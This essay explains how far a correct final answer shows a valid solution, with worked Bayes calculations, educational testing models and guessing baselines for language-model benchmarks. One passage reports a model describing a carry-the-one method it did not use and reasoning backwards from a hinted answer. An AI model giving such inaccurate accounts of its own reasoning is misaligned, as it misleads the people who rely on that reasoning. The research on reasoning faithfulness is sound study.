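# When a correct final answer is good evidence of a valid solution

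## Final answers, written solutions and what "valid" means

Tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning, for both students and AI systems, mostly ask for a short final answer, such as a number, a formula or the letter of an option. The marker gives the point if it matches the reference answer, which the test setters hold to be correct. Often nobody reads the working. People who use such tests to find out who can reason are therefore inferring good working from a correct final answer. How safe that inference is depends on the problem, the solver, and how easily bad reasoning can lead to the right answer.

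A pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator, leaving 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is wrong. Cancelling means dividing the numerator and denominator by a common factor, and these 6s are only digits, standing for six units in 16 and six tens in 64. Striking them out happens to give the same result as dividing both numbers by 16. On 26/63, the same method gives 2/3, but the true value is about 0.41. MathWorld's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists only three other proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which the method works.

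The pupil's response is a false positive, meaning a correct final answer without a valid solution. A valid solution is a written argument whose steps establish the final answer, whatever method it uses.

### How final-answer grading works

Final-answer grading means marking a response only by whether its final answer matches the reference answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for grading language models, the AI systems that write out their solutions as text. A set of rules or a second language model extracts the final answer from the response. The grading program then converts it to a standard form, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same, and compares it with the reference answer.

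Checking only the final answer is attractive because it requires no mathematician and is as easy for five thousand problems as for fifty. Reading solutions is slower, so when Wang and colleagues wanted people to go through responses line by line, they cut two of their problem sets to 100 problems each.

Checking the final answer doesn't work for every task. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a request for a proof has no short result to match, and that even when there is a result, "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning". Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) go further in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, writing that mathematicians typically reject a result derived by faulty reasoning, even when the number is right. That is a fair description of mathematics as a discipline, but faulty reasoning matters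 less to an engineer who needs only this one number than to a teacher who wants to know whether the pupil can simplify the next fraction.

The alternative is a process check, which is any examination of the reasoning itself by a person, a model or a proof checker (a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language).

### Right answers against valid solutions

Treat final-answer grading as a test for valid solutions, and each response falls into one of four cells.

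| | Valid solution | No valid solution |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer counts as right** | True positive | False positive |
| **Answer counts as wrong** | False negative | True negative |

The false-negative cell contains valid solutions whose final answers are marked wrong. A valid argument cannot establish a wrong answer, so these cases come from faults outside the argument. The solver may miscopy the last line, the reference answer may be mistaken, or the grading program may reject a correct answer in an unfamiliar format. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls answer matching "simple but brittle" for this last reason, and notes that modern systems often add symbolic simplification to catch equivalent forms.

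A test score counts correct final answers, whether or not the solutions behind them are valid. A model that scores 80% may have given valid solutions to 80% of the problems or, in principle, to none. Bayes' rule gives the share of correct answers that have valid solutions (the true positives), using how often the solver reasons validly and how often unsound work still ends in the right answer.

The line between the two columns is less settled than it looks in the table. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted a small model's false positives into six kinds. One kind, "numerical coincidence", is illustrated by the 16/64 cancellation. Another covers errors that don't affect the result, as when a solver finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 but the question asks only for |x|. That kind accounts for 15 of the 131 flaws they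 counted. Wang and colleagues allowed their annotators to overlook minor errors that leave the final answer unchanged, though they also listed calculation errors among the faults that make a false positive. The same slip might therefore count as a flaw in one study and pass in the other. On a strict reading, the |x| solution is invalid because one of its steps is false, though many teachers would forgive it. Two published rates of false positives are comparable only if the annotators were about equally forgiving.

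Gaps are similarly difficult to assess, because no written solution spells out everything. Wang and colleagues count an omission as an error when the missing step is essential, so the annotator has to judge what a reader could reasonably fill in.

### The argument, the process and the ability

People mean different things when they say that a correct answer shows good reasoning. They may mean that the written argument is valid, that the process that produced the answer is reliable and would also get similar questions right, or that the solver has the ability the question was meant to test. These are easy to confuse because they are often true together, but any one of them can be false when another is true.

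A pupil who copies a correct, fully worked solution from a neighbour hands in a valid argument, but copying produces valid arguments only as reliably as the neighbour does.

Another pupil types the sum into a calculator, copies the display, and then makes up working that contains a mistake. The process that produced the answer is very reliable, but the written argument is invalid.

A model can give a valid argument, reached by a reliable process, and still lack the ability that the question was meant to test. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of asking whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines) so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A model that spots a closed loop with an odd number of points can say "no" at once, because colours that alternate around an odd loop must clash where it closes. The theorem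 is sound, the argument is valid, and the method will work next time. But if the examiner wanted to see whether the model could work through the constraints unaided, the answer is mostly evidence that it remembered a theorem. Arkoudas and Batzoglou accept such shortcuts in ordinary use and object to them only as confounders in a test of reasoning.

### Ramanujan's letter

Srinivasa Ramanujan is a famous example of the opposite case, a solver with great ability who gives no valid argument. On 16 January 1913, Ramanujan, a clerk at the Port Trust in Madras who had no degree, wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. He enclosed more than 120 results, by Wolfram's count in *Who Was Ramanujan?*, with almost no proof. In effect, Hardy had a long list of final answers without solutions, and for many of them he had no reference answer either.

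Some he could place. One formula was classical, and he managed to prove two of the integrals himself, with more trouble than he had expected. A group of formulas about continued fractions (fractions whose denominators contain further fractions, without end) beat him completely. One of them reads:

1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) · e^(2π/5)

Both sides come to about 0.99814, though the left side has no obvious connection to the √5 on the right. Hardy (1940), in *Ramanujan*, recalled deciding that such formulas had to be true, because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". He thought fraud less likely, since "great mathematicians are commoner than thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill". L. J. Rogers and G. N. Watson later proved the continued-fraction formulas.

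Ramanujan wrote that he had a function giving the number of primes below x, with an error that was generally zero or some small finite value however large x became. Up to 100 million, he said, the error would usually be zero and sometimes 1 or 2. Hardy later compared an equivalent formula with the known counts. It is out by 228 at 90 million and by 97 at 100 million, below which there are 5,761,455 primes. The formula is a very good approximation, but Ramanujan's much stronger claim was false. The checks he quoted went no higher than x = 1,000, where the formula is out by less than 1.

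Hardy's Royal Society obituary, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920* (1921), attributes the problem to Ramanujan's methods, which relied on divergent series (sums that do not settle to a value) and on a theory of primes that left out the complex zeros of the zeta function, the function that governs how primes are distributed. He still got the leading terms of the classical formulas right, "although by invalid methods", so those terms would be false positives in a test that judged a solution's validity by its final answer.

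Hardy's first reply asked for proofs. Wolfram quotes him as writing, about the primes in particular, that "almost everything depends on the precise rigour of the methods of proof". Ramanujan proposed instead that Hardy verify the results and, if they agreed with Hardy's own, grant "that there may be some truths in my fundamental basis". Ramanujan was inferring a reliable process from correct answers, and he was partly right. His methods, whatever they were, worked very well on series and continued fractions but misled him on primes, and no number of correct continued fractions could have revealed that.

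Of the three conclusions, Hardy was entitled to the one about Ramanujan's ability. He thought formulas like the one above could only come from a mathematician of the highest class, and that judgement can be right even if some items on the list are false. He counted even the faulty formulas as further evidence of Ramanujan's powers, and one of them, a false statement about the coefficients of a series, led to their joint work on partitions (the ways of writing a whole number as a sum). He could conclude nothing about the validity of the arguments, because there were hardly any to judge. When Ramanujan came to Cambridge, Hardy found that he reached his results by "mingled argument, intuition, and induction" and could give no coherent account of how. Hardy had grounds to trust this process where he or others had confirmed its results, but little reason to extend that trust to the primes, where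 he pressed hardest for proofs.

### What reading the solution can test

If Ramanujan had sent proofs and Hardy had found them sound, Hardy would have known that the theorems followed, but not whether Ramanujan had discovered them that way or had seen the results first and built the proofs afterwards. This seldom matters much with human mathematicians, but it matters more with language models because people often read a model's written reasoning as a record of how it got its answer. There is now a fair amount of evidence that the reasoning need not be such a record.

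Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One path of computation estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a valid argument for 95 but not the method the model used. In a more worrying case, on a problem too hard for it to calculate, the model took a hint about the answer and worked backwards to find steps that would lead there, so its answer was only as reliable as the hint.

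In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a model's final answer depends on its written steps. They took problems that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had already solved correctly, altered one written step (changing a 2 to a 7, say), deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The model then reached a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time on grade-school word problems, but 64.5% of the time on multi-step arithmetic from a harder collection, with the same kind of numerical change. So the written steps seem to matter more where the model finds the task hard. The result on easy problems shows that one written step was dispensable, not that the whole text was, since the model could still draw on the question and the untouched earlier steps. But each time the model recovered, it produced a solution with a correct final answer and a false step.

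A model can sometimes find the correct answer without writing any steps. When Mang and colleagues made their model answer directly, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for between 33% and 73% of the problems, depending on the problem set. Getting the correct answer somewhere among 64 candidates is much easier than getting it in one attempt, but the result means that the model often had some information about the answer before it wrote any reasoning.

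Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure causal importance and sufficiency separately. For causal importance, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and measure how likely the model already is to give its eventual answer. For sufficiency, they check whether a second model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does from the reasoning and the question together. Either property can occur without the other. On 18 of 40 puzzle-like tasks, a small model at the end of its training scored under 0.1 for causal importance, where zero means that the reasoning made no difference to the answer. The models were small and the tasks fairly artificial, so the figure may not carry over to larger systems on long problems.

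A process check therefore tests the validity of the written argument directly. It is evidence about the reliability of the process, and about the solver's ability, only to the extent that the text accurately records how the solver reached the answer. Someone who wants to know about the process can interfere with the reasoning, as Jia and Mu did, or set more problems of the same kind, some of which the pupil who cancels sixes would soon get wrong.

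## Bayes' rule applied to a correct answer

Suppose a student answers 1,000 four-option questions, giving a valid solution to half of them and picking an option at random on the rest. All 500 valid solutions end in the correct answer, and so do about 125 of the 500 guesses. Of the 625 correct answers, 500 come from valid solutions, so a correct answer chosen at random has an 80% chance of having a valid solution.

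Bayes' rule is the same count with letters instead of numbers. The prior, π, is the probability, before anyone sees the answer, that this solver gives a valid solution to this problem. The invalid-route success rate, g, is the probability that a response without a valid solution still has the correct final answer. Both lucky guesses and wrong methods that happen to work, such as striking out the 6s in 16/64, count towards g.

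Assume for now that a valid solution always ends in the correct answer. A correct answer can then come about in two ways. Either the solution is valid, which has probability π, or it is not and the answer comes out right anyway, which has probability (1 − π)g. Together they make up the accuracy a, the share of final answers that are correct:

a = π + (1 − π)g

The probability that a solution is valid, given that its answer is correct, is the first part divided by the whole:

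P(valid | correct) = π / (π + (1 − π)g)

The posterior is the probability that a solution is valid after we see that its final answer is correct. One minus the posterior is the share of correct answers that are false positives, meaning that the solutions behind them are invalid.

Solvers also lose points on sound work, for example by miscopying the last line. Let s be the slip rate, the probability that a response whose argument is sound up to that point still gets the answer wrong. The first part shrinks from π to π(1 − s), and the posterior becomes:

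P(valid | correct) = π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + (1 − π)g)

With a slip rate of 5%, the student above keeps 475 of the 500 points for valid work, and the posterior drops only from 0.80 to 0.79. Slips matter more when interpreting a wrong answer. A wrong answer would rule out a valid solution if the student never slipped, but at this rate 25 of the student's 400 wrong answers, about 6%, come from valid work.

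### The same answer from a strong and a weak solver

The rule is easier to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Leaving slips aside again, the odds of a valid solution after a correct answer are π to (1 − π)g, which is the odds beforehand multiplied by 1/g:

odds after = π/(1 − π) × 1/g

The multiplier 1/g is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as likely a correct answer is when the solution is valid as when it is not. For blind guesses among four options, the ratio is 4. With slips, it becomes (1 − s)/g.

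| Prior π | g | Odds before | Multiplier | Odds after | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 to 1 | 4 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 to 99 | 1,000 | about 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 to 99 | 10 | about 1 to 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 10 | 90 to 1 | 0.99 |

The last two rows could describe the same answer to the same question. The answer is a very good reason to believe the solution is valid if it comes from someone who solves nine in ten such problems, but a poor reason if it comes from someone who solves one in a hundred. A marker who gave the weaker solver credit for valid reasoning would be wrong ten times out of eleven. The answer multiplies the odds of a valid solution by ten in both cases, but the weaker solver's prior odds are so low that the solution is still probably invalid.

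The two solvers may also differ in g. A strong solver who fails to complete a valid solution often still has a good idea of what the answer should look like, which raises g and makes the multiplier smaller. But g would have to be much higher for the strong solver to make the two posteriors equal. Even if half of the strong solver's unsound attempts gave the right answer, the posterior would still be 0.95.

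The second row shows that a correct answer can be convincing even from a weak solver. The prior is as low as in the third row, but an unsound attempt reaches the correct answer only once in a thousand times, so the posterior rises to 0.91. If g really is that small, surprise at the solver's success is not a reason to dismiss it.

### How small g has to be

A marker might instead start from the confidence they want and ask what kind of question could provide it. Call the wanted confidence t, and require the posterior to be at least t:

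π / (π + (1 − π)g) ≥ t

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in g gives:

g ≤ π(1 − t) / (t(1 − π))

Suppose a solver gives valid solutions to a fifth of problems like this one, and a marker wants to be 95% sure that a correct answer came from a valid solution. Then g, the chance that an unsound attempt gets the correct answer, can be at most 0.2 × 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.8), which is about 0.013, or one success in 76 unsound attempts. A four-option question is far above this limit, because a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. A question whose answer is a three-digit number is easily within it if unsound attempts are blind guesses, but perhaps not if a quick unsound method tends to find the number.

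For a solver who manages only one such problem in a hundred, the limit falls to about one in 1,900. At a prior of 0.6, it rises to one in 13. Once the prior reaches 0.95, the limit reaches 1, because the marker is already sure enough without seeing the answer.

The formula also gives the prior needed to reach a given confidence. With four options and blind guessing, a correct answer gives 95% confidence that the solution is valid only if the prior was at least 0.83. So a correct answer to a single four-option question can do little more than confirm what the marker already believed.

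### From one answer to a whole score

Published test results rarely come with a prior. They do come with an accuracy, and for multiple-choice tests there is a common way of working back from it. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, assumes that a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest. If c is the chance rate (0.25 for four options), then a = K + (1 − K)c, and rearranging gives:

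K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

This is the accuracy equation with K in place of π and c in place of g. Of the correct answers, a share K/a were known and the remaining (1 − K)c/a were lucky guesses.

One of Althoubi's cases is Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, tried each question eight times, and had an accuracy of 0.629. K is then 0.379/0.75, or about 0.51. Out of every 1,000 answers, the model knew 505 and guessed 495. The guesses produced 124 correct answers and 371 wrong ones, so about a fifth of the 629 correct answers were lucky.

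An old exam-marking method gives the same K. It deducts a third of a mark for each wrong answer on a four-option test, and 629 − 371/3 is also about 505. If everyone answers every question, the deduction only rescales the scores. If solvers can leave questions blank, a larger deduction can also discourage guessing, because a blind guess then lowers the expected score. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends considering such negative marking for language models, along with two other schemes, one in which the solver states a confidence for each option and one in which the solver crosses out wrong options until unsure. All three deter guessing and reward models that can identify gaps in their knowledge, though the paper notes that they are rare in tests for people.

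K measures "knowing the answer", and a model that remembers the answer from its training data knows it even if the reasoning it writes down is invalid. So even if the guessing assumption is exactly right, K is better read as an upper limit on the share of valid solutions.

### Why the model's own output cannot expose every lucky guess

It would be useful to tell from a response whether its correct answer was lucky. People have tried using the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the length of its reasoning, the number of times it writes "maybe", and how often repeated attempts agree. Althoubi works out a limit on how well any such signal can separate right answers from wrong ones.

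The usual measure is the AUROC. Pick one correct answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the probability that the signal is higher for the correct one, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is a coin toss. Now suppose that the signal is as good as it could be. With probability K/a the correct answer is one the model knew, and an ideal signal always ranks it above the wrong one. With probability (1 − K)c/a the correct answer was a lucky guess. Then both answers are guesses, nothing in the model's output distinguishes them, and the signal can only do as well as a coin toss. The ceiling is therefore:

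ceiling = K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

For Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, that is 0.80 + 0.10, or 0.90. The table compares this case with two others, using agreement between repeated attempts as the signal. Althoubi used 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test.

| Model and test | Accuracy | K | Lucky share of correct answers | Ceiling | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.386 | 0.18 | 53% | 0.735 | 0.605 |
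| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.629 | 0.51 | 20% | 0.902 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 0.833 | 0.81 | 2% | 0.989 | 0.723 |

Althoubi points out that no signal could have scored above 0.735 when more than half of the correct answers were lucky guesses, so Gemma's 0.605 doesn't show that the signal was useless. Luck doesn't explain the last row, where almost none of the correct answers are guesses and agreement is still far below the maximum.

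The ceiling limits how well a signal can predict which answers are right, not how well it can detect guesses. A signal that identified every guess would reach the ceiling exactly, and a marker who had one could discard all the guesses, lucky and unlucky. Agreement falls short because it detects guesses poorly. When a model repeatedly picks the same unfounded option, its answers agree as much as when it has a sound basis for its answer. If Qwen3-8B guessed uniformly, two of its wrong answers to the same question would match a third of the time, but Althoubi found that they matched 77% of the time.

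All sixteen combinations of model and test in the study stayed under their ceilings, the closest by 0.094. This is weaker support for the knows-or-guesses model than it sounds, because every ceiling on MMLU-Pro was 0.98 or higher. A fairly ordinary signal would have stayed below that even if the knows-or-guesses model were wrong.

Partial knowledge is the more serious difficulty. Someone who rules out one of four options and then guesses is right a third of the time, and someone who rules out two is right half the time. Using those rates in place of c for Qwen3-8B raises the lucky share of its correct answers from 20% to 29% and 59%, respectively. Althoubi acknowledges the problem and notes that partial knowledge lowers both K and the ceiling. If a question has a tempting wrong option, solvers without a valid solution may instead do worse than chance, which makes K too low. The formula assumes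 that guesses succeed at the chance rate on average, even if they aren't evenly spread. Accuracy alone cannot show whether that assumption holds.

### Slips and guesses in educational testing

Tutoring software has relied on this calculation for decades. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1995, a program estimates whether a student has learned a skill from the steps the student gets right and wrong. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (van de Sande, 2013) lists four parameters: the probabilities that the student knows the skill at the start, guesses correctly without knowing it, makes a mistake despite knowing it (a slip), and learns it at each opportunity.

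After a correct step, the program applies the posterior formula with slips, as above. It then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill. With the values in one of van de Sande's illustrations (initial probability 0.36, guess rate 0.3, slip rate 0.05, learning rate 0.1), a first correct step raises the estimate to 0.64, and the allowance for learning raises it to 0.68. Two more correct steps raise it to 0.88 and then 0.96. If the first step is wrong, the estimate falls to 0.13.

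Evidence builds up this quickly because the program treats each guess as independent of the others. Suppose the skill is simplifying fractions, and the exercise consists of 16/64 and the three other fractions on which striking out digits works. A pupil who cancels digits gets all four right, and the program's estimate reaches 0.99. The program uses a guess rate of 0.3, but this pupil's rate on these questions is 1. More correct answers are further evidence of the skill only if the unsound method would have failed on some of the questions.

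A correct answer raises the probability of a valid solution only if valid solutions are more likely than invalid ones to give correct answers, which requires g + s to be less than 1. Van de Sande shows that when g + s is greater than 1, the program lowers its estimate after correct steps and raises it after wrong ones.

A harder problem is that nobody observes the prior or the guess rate directly. When researchers fit knowledge tracing to the average results of a class, different pairs of values can fit equally well. For example, suppose two classes both have van de Sande's slip and learning rates. In the first, 56% of the students know the skill at the start and nobody ever guesses correctly. In the second, fewer than 8% know it and the rest guess correctly half the time. Both classes get 53% of first steps right and have identical averages at every later step. Yet a correct first step proves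 that a student in the first class knows the skill, while for a student in the second class the probability is only 13%.

So an average score is not enough to determine how much evidence a correct answer provides. Van de Sande finds that the ambiguity disappears when the program follows individual students, provided there are both right and wrong steps. This makes sense because a guesser's correct answers are mixed with wrong ones, whereas a student who has learned the skill makes only occasional slips.

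The DINA model, another standard tool in educational testing, gives each question its own slip and guess rates. It treats a student as able to answer a question only if the student has mastered every skill it requires, so it doesn't account for partial knowledge either. Statisticians estimate the rates from many people's answers to many questions, and *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017) shows when those answers contain enough information to do so.

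Others fix the guess rate by convention. *Theory of self-learning Q-matrix* (2010) suggests 1/n for a question with n options and zero for an open question such as (3 + 2) × 2. Zero is reasonable there because the obvious mistake, ignoring the brackets, gives 7 instead of 10. Zero would be a bad choice for 16/64, also an open question.

Test designers who are concerned about guessing often prefer to prevent it. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) describes an assessment meant to find a student's knowledge state, the exact set of problem types the student has mastered. Beginning algebra may have 650 types and many millions of possible states, and the assessment has to find the right state in about 25 to 35 questions. After each answer, the program raises the probability of the states consistent with that answer. It then asks about a type that the student seems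 about equally likely to get right or wrong.

The theory allows for both careless errors and lucky guesses, at a different rate for each problem type. But Doignon and Falmagne warn that in real use lucky guesses would make the result "practically useless", and they advise against multiple choice. ALEKS, the commercial system built on their theory, rarely uses multiple choice, and then only with so many possible responses that a lucky guess is very unlikely. *Learning Sequences* (Eppstein, 2008) describes the same design from a programmer's perspective. Because lucky guesses are so rare, careless mistakes affect the accuracy of the assessment much more than lucky guesses do, and the program needs separate rates for the two.

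The odds form shows why the designers are so strict. If guesses almost never succeed, one correct answer is nearly conclusive. On multiple-choice questions with four options, each correct answer multiplies the odds by at most 4, so going from even odds to 99 to 1 takes four correct answers in a row on the same type of problem. An assessment of 30 questions that has to cover hundreds of types has too few questions to repeat each type that often.

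Knowledge spaces also give a better prior than a general impression of the student, because some types of problem are prerequisites for others. As Eppstein explains, nobody can do multi-digit addition without first learning to add single digits, so success on multi-digit problems raises the probability that the student can add single digits before the program has tested that skill.

### Should the prior count at all?

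The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo argues that results are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that it would probably have failed if it were false. For a correct answer, the severity of the test depends only on g, not on the prior. A four-option question is not a very severe test, because an invalid solution would fail it 75% of the time. An invalid solution would almost always fail a question with g = 0.001.

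Mayo defends this position in *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014), a post on her blog, Error Statistics. She imagines a student, Isaac, who scores very well on a battery of tests. Students who are ready for college almost always score this well, but only 5% of students who are not ready do. Isaac comes from Fewready Town, where one student in a thousand is ready. Bayes' rule with π = 0.001 and g = 0.05 gives a posterior of about 0.02, so Isaac is probably not ready despite his scores.

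Mayo objects that one in a thousand is the probability that a student drawn at random from the town is ready, and it doesn't follow that Isaac has the same probability. She also points out that if a posterior of 0.02 is grounds for thinking Isaac unready, then no score Isaac got could have helped, because a low score would have counted against readiness even more. A student from a town where most people are ready would be judged ready on the same scores, so Isaac has to do better than others to get the same credit. One reader of the post adds that students who sit such tests usually have some reason to think they are ready, which makes the town's average the wrong starting point.

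A Bayesian can reply that Isaac's scores did count, since they multiplied the odds of readiness by 20. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, reviews the dispute and thinks neither side has a decisive argument. Mayo accepts using a known frequency when the case is a random draw from a known population, as when a doctor screens people picked at random for a disease. Dethier notes that Bayes' rule doesn't require Bayesians to use the town's average as Isaac's prior. But he finds it troubling that information about Isaac's neighbours can outweigh a good test of Isaac, especially because where people live in the United States is a good proxy for race.

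Whether to use the prior in final-answer grading depends on what the marker is deciding. Someone who collects 10,000 correct answers from a weak model and wants to know how many have valid solutions is drawing from a known population, and could badly overestimate the number without the prior. An examiner who has to treat candidates equally has good reason to leave it out and to set questions with a small g, so that the prior has little effect.

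Judging the question itself requires the likelihood ratio as well as the posterior. If a solver has a prior of 0.99 and unsound attempts reach the correct answer 90% of the time, the posterior after a correct answer is 0.991. The solution is almost certainly valid, but the correct answer added very little evidence of that.

### Unknown priors, uneven problems and degrees of validity

A marker who doesn't know the prior π can try a range of values, such as 0.1 to 0.4. If g is 0.001, the posterior lies between 0.991 and 0.999, so the uncertainty about π hardly matters. If g is 0.25, the posterior lies between 0.31 and 0.73, which gives the marker little basis for a decision. Reducing g is often more useful than estimating π.

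The prior also varies between problems, even for the same solver, and an average can hide this. Suppose half the problems on a test are easy for a model (π = 0.98) and half are hard (π = 0.02), with g = 0.1 throughout. Overall, 91% of the correct answers have valid solutions, but the figure is 99.8% on the easy problems and 17% on the hard ones. The 91% is the right figure for using all the correct answers together, for instance as training examples. It is far too high for a hard problem that the model unexpectedly got right, which is probably the answer people will want to discuss.

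Validity may be a matter of degree. Mayo makes a similar complaint about Isaac, saying that she would want degrees of readiness, and written solutions certainly come in degrees. Bayes' rule can handle this if each grade of solution has a prior and a success rate. Given a correct answer, the posterior for any grade is its prior times its success rate, divided by the sum of those products over all the grades.

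Suppose a third of a solver's responses are complete arguments, a third have a small gap, and a third are unsound, and that these give the correct answer 100%, 90% and 10% of the time, respectively. Then 50% of the responses with correct answers are complete arguments, 45% have a small gap, and 5% are unsound. Selecting for correct answers removes most of the unsound work but barely separates the complete arguments from the ones with gaps, because both usually lead to the right answer. A strict marker who requires a complete argument would accept 50% of the remaining solutions as valid, and a lenient marker who allows small gaps would accept 95%.

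## How many answers a guesser really has to choose from

To apply Bayes' rule to a correct answer, a marker needs a value for g, the chance that a response without a valid solution still reaches the correct answer. The obvious way to estimate g is to count the possible answers. If a question allows N answers and a guesser picks each with equal probability, g = 1/N. That is 0.2 for five options and 0.001 for a whole number from 0 to 999.

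The nominal answer space is all the answers the question's format allows, and N is its size. People and models without a valid solution rarely spread their guesses evenly over these answers. Most of their guesses fall on a few answers, which make up the effective answer space. As a result, g can be far above 1/N if the correct answer is one of those few, and far below 1/N if it isn't.

A little algebra shows when counting works. Suppose a guesser ignores the question and gives answer x with probability q(x), and let p(x) be the share of problems on the test whose correct answer is x. The average success rate is the sum over all the answers:

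average g = Σ p(x) q(x)

If either p or q is uniform over the N answers, the sum is 1/N. So a guesser who always picks option C does no better than 1/N on a test whose setters randomize the position of the correct option. For g to differ from 1/N, the correct answers and the guesses must both be non-uniform, or the guesser must get clues from the question.

### Wrong options that attract weak students

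The Force Concept Inventory is a physics test of 30 questions with five options each. Its wrong options include common beliefs about motion, and a student who holds one of those beliefs doesn't pick at random. Wang and Bao (2010), in *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory*, estimated how often guessing succeeds on each question, using the answers of 2,802 students who took the test near the start of a mechanics course at Ohio State University.

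Item response theory fits a curve to each question, relating a student's proficiency to the probability of a correct answer. Wang and Bao used a version with three parameters per question:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)L, where L = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.7d(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's proficiency, b is the difficulty of the question, and d is how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones. L is close to 0 for very weak students and close to 1 for very strong ones, so a very weak student answers correctly with probability close to c, the guessing parameter. The right-hand side equals L + (1 − L)c, which is the accuracy equation with L in place of π and c in place of g. So c is an estimate of g based on students' answers instead of the number of options.

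If students guessed uniformly, c would be 20% on every question. The fitted values run from 2% to 34%, with 21 of the 30 below 20% and an average of about 14%. A correct answer multiplies the odds that the student understands the physics by 50 on question 26, where c is 2%, but by only 3 on question 16, where c is 34%.

Only 14% of the 2,802 students answered question 26 correctly, less than the 20% that would be expected if they had all guessed blindly. The knows-or-guesses formula would therefore put the share of students who knew the answer at minus 7.5%. Wang and Bao note that a very low guessing parameter may point to a strong distractor, a wrong option that attracts weaker students.

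The estimates are less reliable for easy questions, because hardly any students are weak enough to show how often pure guessing succeeds. On question 1, which 85% of the students got right, the fitted curve gives someone three standard deviations below average a 32% chance of success. Only about four of the 2,802 students would be that weak, so the fitted c of 21% is an extrapolation. The model also uses the same c for every student, although one who half remembers a wrong rule may be more likely to choose the wrong option than one who has no idea.

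### Common answers and loose tolerances

Questions without options are easier to guess than the number of possible answers suggests, even when that number may be unlimited, because test setters like tidy answers. Suppose the answers to a set of problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, ten common answers account for 5% of the problems each, and the other 990 numbers share the remaining half. Someone who always guesses the same common answer is right one time in 20, compared with one time in 1,000 if all the numbers were equally common.

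Generous marking has a similar effect. Suppose the marker of a physics question accepts anything within 5% of the reference answer, and a student knows only that the answer lies between 10 and 100. If the student guesses evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a number between 10 and 20 is as likely as one between 40 and 80, the chance of success is:

ln(1.05/0.95) / ln(100/10) ≈ 0.10 / 2.30 ≈ 0.043

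The student's chance of guessing correctly is one in 23, although there are 900 possible answers with three significant figures between 10.0 and 99.9. With a tolerance of 1%, the chance is one in 115. Both figures assume that the student roughly knows the size of the answer. With no idea of the order of magnitude, the guess would be much less likely to succeed at either tolerance.

### A list of answers against language models

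*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a guesser could do without reading the questions. It used 128 test problems from MATH, a set of challenging mathematics problems with free-form answers. The guesser tried the final answers from MATH's separate training problems, from most to least common, on every test problem. The first 1,000 answers included the correct one for 73% of the problems.

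Anyone with the training set could therefore list 1,000 answers in advance and cover nearly three-quarters of the test, even though the test nominally sets no limit on possible answers. This is not much of a threat when a test allows only one attempt, because an answer picked at random from the list would be right less than once in a thousand tries. Answers near the top must do better than average. The list becomes dangerous when a test allows many attempts.

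Researchers who study language models often do allow many attempts. They report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts has the correct final answer, and it can rise a lot with k. Brown and colleagues (2024), whose samples Yona and colleagues reused, found that a very small model, Pythia-160M, got 0.27% of the MATH problems right with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. The list did better than that with only 1,000 attempts, so the model's rise to 57% doesn't show that it has hidden mathematical ability.

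Yona and colleagues compared the list with twelve models at up to 1,000 attempts each. All eight Pythia models did worse than the list, including the largest, Pythia-12B. Llama-3-70B, a much stronger model, reached 97%. To show how much of a score goes beyond guessing, the researchers rescale it so that the list scores 0 and a perfect solver scores 1:

(model's pass@k − list's pass@k) / (1 − list's pass@k)

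For Llama-3-70B at 1,000 attempts, this is 0.24/0.27, or about 0.89. The Pythia models come out negative.

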